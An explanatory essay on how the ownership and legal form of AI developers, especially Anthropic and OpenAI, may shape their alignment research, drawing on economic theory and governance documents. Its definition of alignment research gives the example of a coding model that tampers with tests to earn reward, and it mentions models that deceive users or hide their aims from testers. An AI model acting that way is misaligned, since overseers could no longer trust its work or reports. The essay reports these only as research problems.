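# Does the Ownership of an AI Developer Change Its Alignment Research Priorities?

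## Who owns AI developers, and what alignment research is

An AI developer is an organisation that trains large AI models that write text and code or carry out tasks for users. Stock-market investors own some developers, and founders, venture capital funds, charities and governments own or run others. These owners want different things, so the kind of owner might affect how hard a developer works on making its models safe and which parts of that problem it works on.

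Some prominent people think the ownership of an AI developer changes its alignment research priorities. In April 2025, a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a restructuring at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They feared it would end a nonprofit's control over the business. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar, recounts the episode in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* but finds no reliable basis for assuming that a start-up with a special public-interest structure serves the public better than an ordinary one.

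Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable. This is a narrower matter than the public interest at large. For example, suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing a program that works. Alignment researchers would try to find out why this happens and train the model not to do it, using a method that still works when the model is smarter than the people checking it.

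Safety research includes alignment research as well as work on misuse, robustness (whether a model behaves well under strange or hostile input), testing for dangerous capabilities, and harms in everyday use. A developer that measures whether its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is doing safety research but not alignment research, since the model might be following the amateur's wishes. Weiss notes that many writers use the two terms interchangeably. This makes alignment research hard to measure, because a large "safety" budget could go mostly to content filters.

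### Ownership and control

Ownership is the right to a developer's profits, and control is the power to appoint its directors and direct its decisions. The owner of a corner shop has both, but several AI developers have separated them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes some shares that carry votes but no claim on profits, and others that carry the reverse. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's shares but appoints and removes every director. Classifying developers by shareholdings alone would therefore misclassify OpenAI.

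### The legal forms

A public company is owned by its shareholders, not the state, and its shares trade on a stock exchange. Shareholders receive the profits through dividends or a rising share price. They elect the directors, though founders often keep shares with extra votes, and they can sue directors who neglect their interests. On Weiss's account of the law in Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, a suit against directors who spent heavily on safety would probably fail. Directors there may spend on safety if they believe that unsafe AI is bad for business in the long run. Courts do not interfere with the decisions of informed directors who have no conflict of interest unless the shareholder can show bad faith, or waste so extreme as to be irrational. An ordinary company can therefore fund a great deal of alignment research if its directors want to.

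The same law covers a privately held company, whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Founders, staff and invited investors hold the shares. The investors usually have preferred shares, which entitle them to get their original investment back before anyone else receives money from a sale. They can swap these for ordinary shares if the company does well. Board seats tend to pass from founders to investors as the company raises more money. Weiss writes that investors can sue but seldom do, because a venture capitalist known for suing founders will struggle to find new ones to back.

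A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A PBC can also be a public company, with shares that trade on an exchange. Its shareholders still take the profits, and by default they elect the directors.

A PBC's distinguishing feature is its directors' duty, which few people can enforce. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) lets shareholders sue only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, which would put a 2% stake at more than $40 billion. At that afternoon's price of about $95 a share, $2 million bought about 21,000 shares.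 Now that Anthropic is listed, a modest group of investors can therefore own enough shares to sue over its mission.

They would still find it hard to win, since the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Weiss reports that no such suit is known in Delaware. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that, as far as he knew, the public has no standing to sue, and he called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate". Outsiders may not learn how the directors struck the balance, because the Delaware Code lets each PBC decide whether to publish its periodic statement on the subject.

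OpenAI invented the capped-profit company. When OpenAI (2019) announced it, first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, its statement of mission, came first even if they lost money as a result, which left them few grounds to sue. Weiss quotes critics who thought a cap of 100 times was too high to change anyone's behaviour.

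OpenAI gave up the capped-profit form in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Evidence about the capped-profit form is therefore historical and comes from one developer over six and a half years.

A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to anyone and must spend any surplus on its charitable or public purpose. Directors commonly choose their own successors, and the main outside check is the state attorney general, who can go to court if the directors stray from that purpose. This is why the signatories of the 2025 letter wrote to two attorneys general rather than to OpenAI's investors.

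A state laboratory is a research body that a government owns, or mainly funds and directs, whether or not it trains large models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies have built. Any income a state laboratory earns stays with it or goes to the treasury, and ministers or officials choose its leaders. It has no shareholders who could sue, so it is held accountable through budgets, audits and politics.

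### The main developers in December 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share offering in history, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

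| Developer | Legal form | Who takes the profits | Who appoints the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Privately held PBC | Shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since 19 November 2026 | Shareholders, including Google and Amazon | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects the majority |
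| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a public company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Public company | Shareholders | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| Microsoft | Public company | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a public company | SpaceX's shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk has the largest vote |
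| DeepSeek | Privately held Chinese company | Its owners, chiefly founder Liang Wenfeng | Liang, as controlling owner |
| Mistral | Privately held French company | Founders, staff and investors | Founders and investors |
| Technology Innovation Institute | State laboratory in Abu Dhabi; trains the Falcon models | Government of Abu Dhabi | Government of Abu Dhabi |
| Allen Institute for AI | American nonprofit; trains the OLMo models | Nobody | Its own board |

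These labels can change without much notice. xAI became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the PBC) in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. The company continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year, so a researcher who relied on those filings would have recorded the wrong legal form.

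### Funding, publication and action

A developer's alignment priorities show up in which research it gives staff, money and computing power, what it publishes, and whether it delays a release or changes a model because of a worrying result. Ownership might affect each of these differently.

A developer can do well on one count and badly on another. It might fund a large alignment team but keep the results private because they make its product better than a rival's. Or it might publish a great deal, which helps with hiring, but release the model on the planned date regardless of the findings. An owner who wants quick returns could be happy with the papers and object only to delaying a release. Israel told TIME that time on the market with the best model is worth money, while more weeks of testing give more confidence that a launch is safe.

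The three also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. Anyone can count papers. Spending is much harder to see, and even a fairly open announcement may leave out the useful number. In 2019, OpenAI disclosed that it employed around 100 people across capabilities, safety and policy, but gave no figure for any one area. As for action, outsiders mostly hear about launches that went ahead, not those that someone stopped.

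### Why developers are hard to compare

The table has only ten developers, and several legal forms have a single example. Anything peculiar to the Allen Institute for AI, for example, will look like an effect of being a nonprofit. The ten developers are also not fully separate cases, since Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic.

Developers also change together as models improve. The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that year for AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, and that Altman and Musk later backed him. The three leaders agreed on this although, by that September, Musk's developer belonged to a listed company, a foundation controlled Altman's, and Amodei's was a PBC that had not yet listed.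 Someone who studied only one of these developers before and after a change of owner could easily attribute to the new owner a shift that was happening across developers.

Selection can also make a company's legal form look like the cause of safety work its founders would have done anyway, because founders who already care about safety may choose an unusual form. At Anthropic, for example, all seven co-founders came from OpenAI, where Amodei had written most of the charter, TIME reported. They left over concerns about OpenAI's direction, and when they started Anthropic in 2021 they deliberately ignored the usual advice against experimenting with a company's structure. The form they chose, a PBC, was rare. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in PBCs between 2013 and 2019, against some 50,000 venture capital investments overall. If Anthropic does more alignment research than a conventional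 company of its size, the PBC form may have helped, or the same seven people might have done just as much inside an ordinary corporation.

Investors and staff also tend to choose developers whose priorities match their own. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, both known for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI, led Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. In 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. A move like that raises one developer's alignment output and lowers the other's, so the difference in output between two legal forms grows even though neither form has changed.

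Funding also makes the effect of ownership harder to isolate. Weiss argues that only start-ups with exceptional bargaining power can persuade investors to accept an unusual structure. Anthropic's first large round raised $124 million, when the median for that stage was $11 million. Developers with unusual structures are therefore also unusually rich, and can afford alignment researchers whoever owns them.

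## What economic theory predicts

Even at a rich developer, someone has to decide to pay for alignment research. Economists and legal scholars developed most of the relevant arguments decades ago in work on charities, prisons and drug research, and those arguments don't all favour the same kind of owner.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann tried to explain why nonprofits exist in markets where ordinary companies could sell the same service. A family choosing a nursing home for a parent with dementia, for example, cannot see how the staff behave at night, and the parent cannot tell them. The owners of a for-profit home can cut the night shift and keep the savings. Nobody may take the profits of a nonprofit home, so its managers gain less from cheating and the family has some reason to trust it more. Scholars call this theory contract failure because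 families cannot hold a home to a standard of care they cannot check.

AI customers are in a similar position. They quickly find out whether a coding model writes good programs, but they can't find out whether it would still do as they intend if it were far more capable or could tell that nobody was checking. On Hansmann's theory, a nonprofit developer has less to gain from skimping on the research that customers can't see.

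Not everyone accepts the contract-failure theory. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is a mistake. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts the theory for donors but not for customers. A donor to famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive, whereas a customer at least receives something. The donor version suits alignment research better, since hardly anyone buys such research as a product and OpenAI relied on donations in its first years.

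The theory of contract failure concerns only the people who pay, while a misaligned model could hurt people who never bought anything. At OpenAI, the ban on distributing profits covers only the nonprofit at the top, not the business beneath it.

### Cost cuts that no contract forbids

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a state should run a prison itself and when it should hire a company. The choice matters because no contract covers everything the state wants, and the prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. If a contract could cover everything, a contractor and a civil servant would have to deliver the same thing.

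In their model, a prison manager can look for ways to cut costs, which also lower quality, or for ways to improve quality, which also cost money. A private owner can hire cheaper guards without permission and keep the whole saving. An improvement earns the owner nothing until the state agrees to pay for it, and the two sides then split the gain. A state manager needs permission for either kind of change, and the state can replace the manager and keep using the manager's ideas. The table shows the share of each effect that the person running the prison has a reason to care about. Society would want that person to care about all of it.

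| Who runs the prison | Saving from a cost cut | Damage from the cut | Gain from an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner | All | None | Half |
| State manager, hard to replace | Half | Half | Half |
| State manager, easy to replace | Less than half | Less than half | Less than half |

The private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the state manager does too little of both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. State ownership is better when cost cuts destroy nearly as much value as they save and either there is little room to improve quality or state managers are hard to replace. Private ownership is better when cost cuts do little damage.

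Hart and colleagues point out that regulation is also an incomplete contract, so their argument can apply to AI developers even though governments don't hire them the way they hire prison companies. A regulator can order a developer to run a list of tests before a release, but would find it much harder to order the developer to understand why the model passed them. A profit-seeking owner can save money by doing less of that research without breaking any rule.

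The model also assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. This simplification is reasonable for prisons but not for AI, where a developer might save $10 million on research and cause billions of dollars of harm. Dropping the assumption strengthens the case for state ownership, as long as the officials who must approve the cut can foresee the harm.

But alignment research is also a quality improvement, and a state manager has the weakest reasons to pursue one. Many of the methods that very capable systems would need have not been invented yet. This is a problem for the proposal in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) to separate all AI research from the profit motive, perhaps through a national laboratory or an international one modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Such a laboratory would have no shareholders pressing it to drop checks,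 but it might also have nobody with much to gain from inventing a better method.

Selling shares to the public doesn't remove the private owner's bias toward cutting costs. When owners and managers are different people, Hart and colleagues expect them to share the savings and still ignore the damage to quality. Their theory distinguishes private from state ownership, and it gives no reason to think that a founder who owns a whole company would cut costs less than a listed company's shareholders would.

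### Scientists' freedom and managers' direction

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) start from the fact that scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so. They cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs with more freedom paid substantially less.

The main example is a drug that takes ten stages of research and is worth $10 billion if every stage succeeds. At the last stage, wages are tiny compared with the prize, so it matters most that everyone works on the task, which a company can order its scientists to do but a university can't. At the first stage, there might be one chance in a thousand that the nine later stages all succeed, so a success is worth only about $10 million and wages matter much more. If a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and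 an academic costs $100,000, the university may be the better place for the work, even though some of its scientists will choose to work on other things.

Companies also tend to drop side branches of research. Suppose one idea could lead to an applied project two stages from the market or a basic project five stages away. The basic project might be worth more at academic wages but lose money at company wages, so the company puts everyone on the applied project. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, similarly predicts that private researchers concentrate on late-stage work that ends in patents.

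Some companies, including Google and 3M, let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But in the model, managers look more closely at scientists' work as the payoff gets nearer, because more money is at stake. University administrators don't share in any profit, so they have little reason to interfere, which makes their promise of freedom believable.

Alignment research for systems that nobody has built is very early-stage work. The theory predicts that a company will prefer the branch closest to its product, such as making the current AI model follow instructions, and will move researchers to that branch as a launch approaches. A nonprofit that leaves its researchers alone should cover more questions, but these may not be useful, since scientists in the economic model sometimes choose puzzles with no value to anyone else. Freedom also doesn't help if the work needs an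 AI model that only a company can afford to train. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that academics are well placed to study AI models' internal workings partly because the work doesn't require the largest models.

### Research whose benefits others share

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies underfund basic research, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the best-known version of the argument. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure. A discovery also costs almost nothing to reuse, so society does best if everyone has it for free, but then the discoverer earns nothing. Charging for a discovery is also hard, because buyers can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. Employees who change jobs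 also take what they know with them.

The problem is worst for basic research, whose only use is in other research. Suppose a developer discovers how to detect that a model is deceiving its users. If it publishes the method, the public gains a great deal, but rivals can copy it, so the developer gains only a short lead. An owner interested only in profit would either leave the work undone or keep the method secret, and secrecy would stop others from building on it.

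Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit-and-loss system must fund some research. He also thought that a large corporation could partly solve the problem of risk by running many projects, each small relative to its total income. That would favour Alphabet or Microsoft over a start-up that depends on one family of models, even if the start-up's charter mentions a public benefit.

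Nelson later revised part of this view. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he still holds that universities and public laboratories share their findings more readily than companies do, but the history of the transistor led him to drop his assumption that basic research goes on with little thought of practical use. A team at Bell Laboratories, a corporate lab, built a device that amplified signals, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out why led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where practical puzzles drive deep research. A company that wants to know why its model lies to customers might likewise fund fundamental alignment research.

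### A rule for funding a project

A simple rule brings these arguments together. It is an illustration, not a formula from any of the papers. An owner funds a project if

b + λh + w(1 − λ)h ≥ c

Here b is the product co-benefit, the income the project adds by making the developer's product more useful or saleable. The expected harm the project averts is h, and λ is the share of that harm the owner would otherwise bear, through lawsuits or lost customers. The rest falls on other people, and w is the weight the owner gives it, which is 0 if the owner ignores harm to others and 1 if the owner counts it as much as their own losses. The project's cost is c.

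Consider two hypothetical projects that each cost 10. Project A trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. It earns the owner b = 12 and prevents h = 5 in harm, so any owner funds it, because the income alone covers the cost. Project B studies whether future models could hide their aims from testers, with b = 1 and h = 40. The company would bear a share λ = 0.1 of that harm, so the owner counts 1 in income and 4 in avoided harm, which is 5 less than the cost. The other 36 units of harm would fall on other people, so the owner funds Project B only if w, the weight it gives to harm to others, is at least 5/36, or about 0.14.

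That standard is easy to meet, since an owner who cares about strangers one-seventh as much as about the company's own losses would fund Project B. If the work delays a launch while rivals move ahead, adding 5 to the cost, the required w doubles to about 0.28. An owner with w = 0.2 would then cancel the project and an owner with w = 0.3 would keep it. Before the race began, nobody could have told these owners apart, because both would have funded the project.

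### What a profit cap changes

A profit cap limits how much the investor can gain but does not change w. Suppose a single investor puts $10 million into a developer with OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment, so the investor can receive at most $1 billion. A careful plan returns $400 million for certain. A fast plan has a 20% chance of returning $4 billion and otherwise returns nothing.

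Without a cap, the fast plan is worth $800 million on average, and an investor who compares average payoffs chooses it. With the cap, the investor receives only $1 billion if the fast plan succeeds, so the plan is worth $200 million on average and the investor chooses the careful plan instead. The cap changes the investor's choice whenever the fast plan's chance of success is between 10% and 40%. Above 40%, the investor chooses the fast plan even with the cap.

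The cap doesn't affect the investor's choice when every possible return is below it. If the careful plan returned $100 million and the fast plan had a 20% chance of returning $900 million, the investor would prefer the fast plan with or without the cap.

OpenAI planned for the excess above the cap to go to its controlling nonprofit. Under that arrangement, the nonprofit in the first example gets nothing from the careful plan and $600 million on average from the fast one. The cap would remove the investor's reason to gamble but give one to a board that wanted money for good works. It therefore works as intended only if the people in control also care about the harm.

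In a May 2025 letter to staff, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Altman called OpenAI's capped-profit structure "complex" and promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Ordinary shares don't cap returns, so they restore investors' incentive to seek the largest possible payoff.

### Whose concern for others counts

A company's w depends on who controls it, and can be lower than any single shareholder's. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, applies it to AI. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a listed company and plans to raise profits by cutting safety. Each small shareholder knows that their shares won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who expect such a bid cut safety themselves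 to prevent it, whereas a founder with most of the votes can refuse it.

Staying private does not guarantee protection from pressure for profit. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but overlooked everyone else with a stake in future profits, especially scarce staff who hold shares and technology companies that supply computing power. Its main evidence is from 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. On this view, a nonprofit or a PBC can drift almost as a listed company does, and the staff's financial stake matters as much as who elects the directors.

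### Liability, competition and self-interested guardians

Defenders of ordinary companies could argue that λ is higher than these examples assume. If courts made developers pay for accidents and customers left developers that had them, profit-seeking owners would fund safety out of self-interest. An owner with w = 0 would fund Project B if λ were at least 0.225, or at least 0.35 during the race.

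This reply is strong for everyday failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that rents its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. The agencies lose money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. The developer therefore profits from safety even if nobody blames it for the accidents. It may still invest too little, because bargaining over the fee leaves it with only part of the gain. If it captured half of Project A's co-benefit, b would fall from 12 to 6. With λ at 0.1, even Project A would then need an owner with w of about 0.78. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard raises investment in safety, though a strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

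The reply is weaker for catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out. A company worth $1 trillion that did $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so λ could not rise much above 0.1 however strict the courts were. Liability therefore covers the smallest share of the largest harms, which are the subject of much alignment research.

Competition limits every kind of owner. A nonprofit whose model falls a year behind loses customers and staff just as a company would. Rivals can also make caution seem pointless. Suppose a rival has an even chance of causing the same harm anyway, so Project B averts 20 units instead of 40. With the cost of delay included, the owner now needs w of about 0.67, and perhaps few owners of any kind care that much.

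Hart and colleagues warn against confusing competition with ownership, since a state can run several rival laboratories and a private company can be a monopoly. They also show that competition works very well when buyers can judge quality, because a seller who lowers quality gets a lower price. Buyers of AI can judge speed and skill far better than alignment, so they reward a developer for launching early but have little means of rewarding it for Project B.

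States and charities also have interests of their own. A government might count military strength as a benefit and ignore harm to foreigners. Arrow cites a colleague's view that officials avoid risky research, which would be a serious fault in alignment research, where few methods are proven. Hart and colleagues add that politicians may keep a service state-run to provide jobs for their supporters.

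*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that AI developers with a mission have a built-in conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. Nothing guarantees that the guardians will direct the forgone profit to alignment research, as they might care more about cheap access to AI or their own standing.

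### Predictions for each legal form

The rule predicts little difference between owners over work like Project A and a large difference over work like Project B. A count of all safety papers could therefore hide an effect that a count by topic would reveal. A mild race should widen the gap between owners because only the more concerned ones continue the work, and a fierce race should close it because they all stop.

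| Legal form | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public company | Funds alignment research that improves its products and little else, unless a founder with most of the votes wants more. If it has many other businesses, it can afford riskier research than a start-up. | Dispersed shareholders and heavy spending on research with no product use |
| Privately held company | Follows its founders' concerns at first, then moves towards product work as investors and staff gain larger stakes. | Priorities that stay the same through several large funding rounds |
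| PBC | Behaves like an ordinary company with the same directors, because few people can enforce their duty. Differs if someone other than the investors appoints them. | A change in research when a company adopts or drops the form but keeps its directors |
| Capped-profit company | Gambles less than an ordinary company, but only when a win could exceed the cap. | No increase in OpenAI's risk-taking after October 2025, if its investors had been close to their caps |
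| Nonprofit | Studies more questions, further from any product, and publishes more. Does less work that needs central direction or very large models. | A narrow programme tied to its own models, or useful results that it keeps private |
| State laboratory | Keeps up checks that a company would drop to save money, and shares its findings. Is slow to invent methods and avoids risky projects. | Dropped checks when budgets tighten, or new methods sooner than companies with similar resources |

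## What charters, share classes and state mandates require

In theory, a public benefit corporation (PBC) should behave differently from an ordinary company only if someone other than its investors appoints its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such an arrangement. Their charters and related agreements specify who can appoint and dismiss directors but are less clear about who can stop a release or direct research. Alphabet and Meta have much simpler charters, and state laboratories work under mandates that ministers and officials can rewrite.

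### Anthropic's purpose and share classes

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could serve that purpose by funding alignment research, but also by selling cheap AI to hospitals or trying to stay ahead of a less careful rival. Scholars quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit.

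Because the purpose is so broad, much depends on who the directors are. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of stock with different rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
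| F (one share) | A holding company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides shareholders' proposals. The co-founders keep 50.1% of that vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Large outside owners such as Amazon and Google have even less say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus,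 reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N.

Going public therefore moved power to the founders. Dispersed shareholders gained a claim on Anthropic's profits in November 2026, but not control of the company. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) analysed the pre-listing charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under that charter, holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred shares, meaning the outside investors, elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. All three seats now depend on the general vote, so the investors have lost the one seat they could fill alone.

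The founders' control has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in the holding company for 90 days. After that, directors would serve three-year terms, with roughly a third up for election each year, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them.

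### How the trust works and how others can overrule it

Anthropic created the trust's special share in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to feel accountable for more than profit at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

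In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The other two were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in alignment research. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds might be good at noticing when management breaks a promise but miss when it neglects an important research question.

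The trust's majority on the board depends on a single seat. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for that seat, or their decision to remove the director without alleging misconduct, and send the matter to a vote of employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employee shares as planned tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and this appears to be one of them.

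Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent. She can serve because Nasdaq exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board.

The founders choose three directors, and the trustees can fill three seats without anyone's permission. Suppose the trustees pick a new designated director whom the founders dislike. If the committee rejects the candidate and the employees agree, the trust has only three directors of its choice, which is presumably what Mowshowitz means in saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But if the employees back the trustees, the founders cannot keep the candidate out.

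The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still unfilled in late October, which left three directors on each side. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break ties on the board, as loops points out. If the new charter has the same rule, Dario Amodei would win any vote that split the two groups until the trustees filled the seat.

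Employees are an odd choice of referee because many of them own ordinary shares, the kind of financial stake that can cause amoral drift. But they know more than most shareholders about which safety work the company is neglecting, and some joined because of that work.

Shareholders may have another way to overrule the trust. Anthropic's original description of the trust included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how large that supermajority had to be. If the provisions survived the listing and count general votes, no such change could pass without the founders, who hold 50.1% of those votes. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties would have to agree.

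### Releases and research at Anthropic

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the prospectus that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors, but they cannot order a study of deceptive models or cancel a launch. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic also had to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

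The trust is better suited to changing Anthropic's research priorities slowly than to stopping a launch. If the trustees learned that Anthropic would release a dangerous model in a week, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the board would then have to instruct management. A week may be too short for that. Over two or three years, however, the trustees could install a board that wanted more alignment research and would appoint executives who agreed.

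It is not clear who makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills.

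Suppliers might have more influence than their non-voting shares suggest. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and related infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But commitments this large give any board, whoever elects it, a strong reason to favour research that brings in revenue.

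### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would not give it control of OpenAI by itself. Control comes from a separate Class N share, explains Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar. Both belong to a coalition of nonprofits that campaigned over the restructuring. The share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The Foundation could sell its whole 26% and keep these powers. (At Anthropic, confusingly, Class N is the class without votes.)

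California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring on conditions that the company accepted in a signed memorandum. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar ones. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission. This is much stricter than a PBC director's ordinary duty to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

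The memorandum also allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic has no known body with comparable power over releases, and its trustees can only work through directors.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing models and responding to dangerous ones, a group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. To intervene in time, the committee needs the test results, which it depends on the company's staff to provide. A rule requiring the committee's signature before every major release would put the burden of acting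 on the executives instead.

Bracy points out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define safety and security decisions. Blocking a model that could help someone make a virus is clearly one, but it is much less clear whether moving ten researchers from the study of deceptive models to a new coding product is. If that is an ordinary budget decision, directors may consider profit when making it. The strict duty might then apply to the release of each model but not to most of the research that would make later models safer.

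Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people often act for both the charity and the business it is supposed to check. To limit this, the attorneys general barred the safety committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from joining the company's board, and gave the Foundation a year to find at least one more director who was not on that board.

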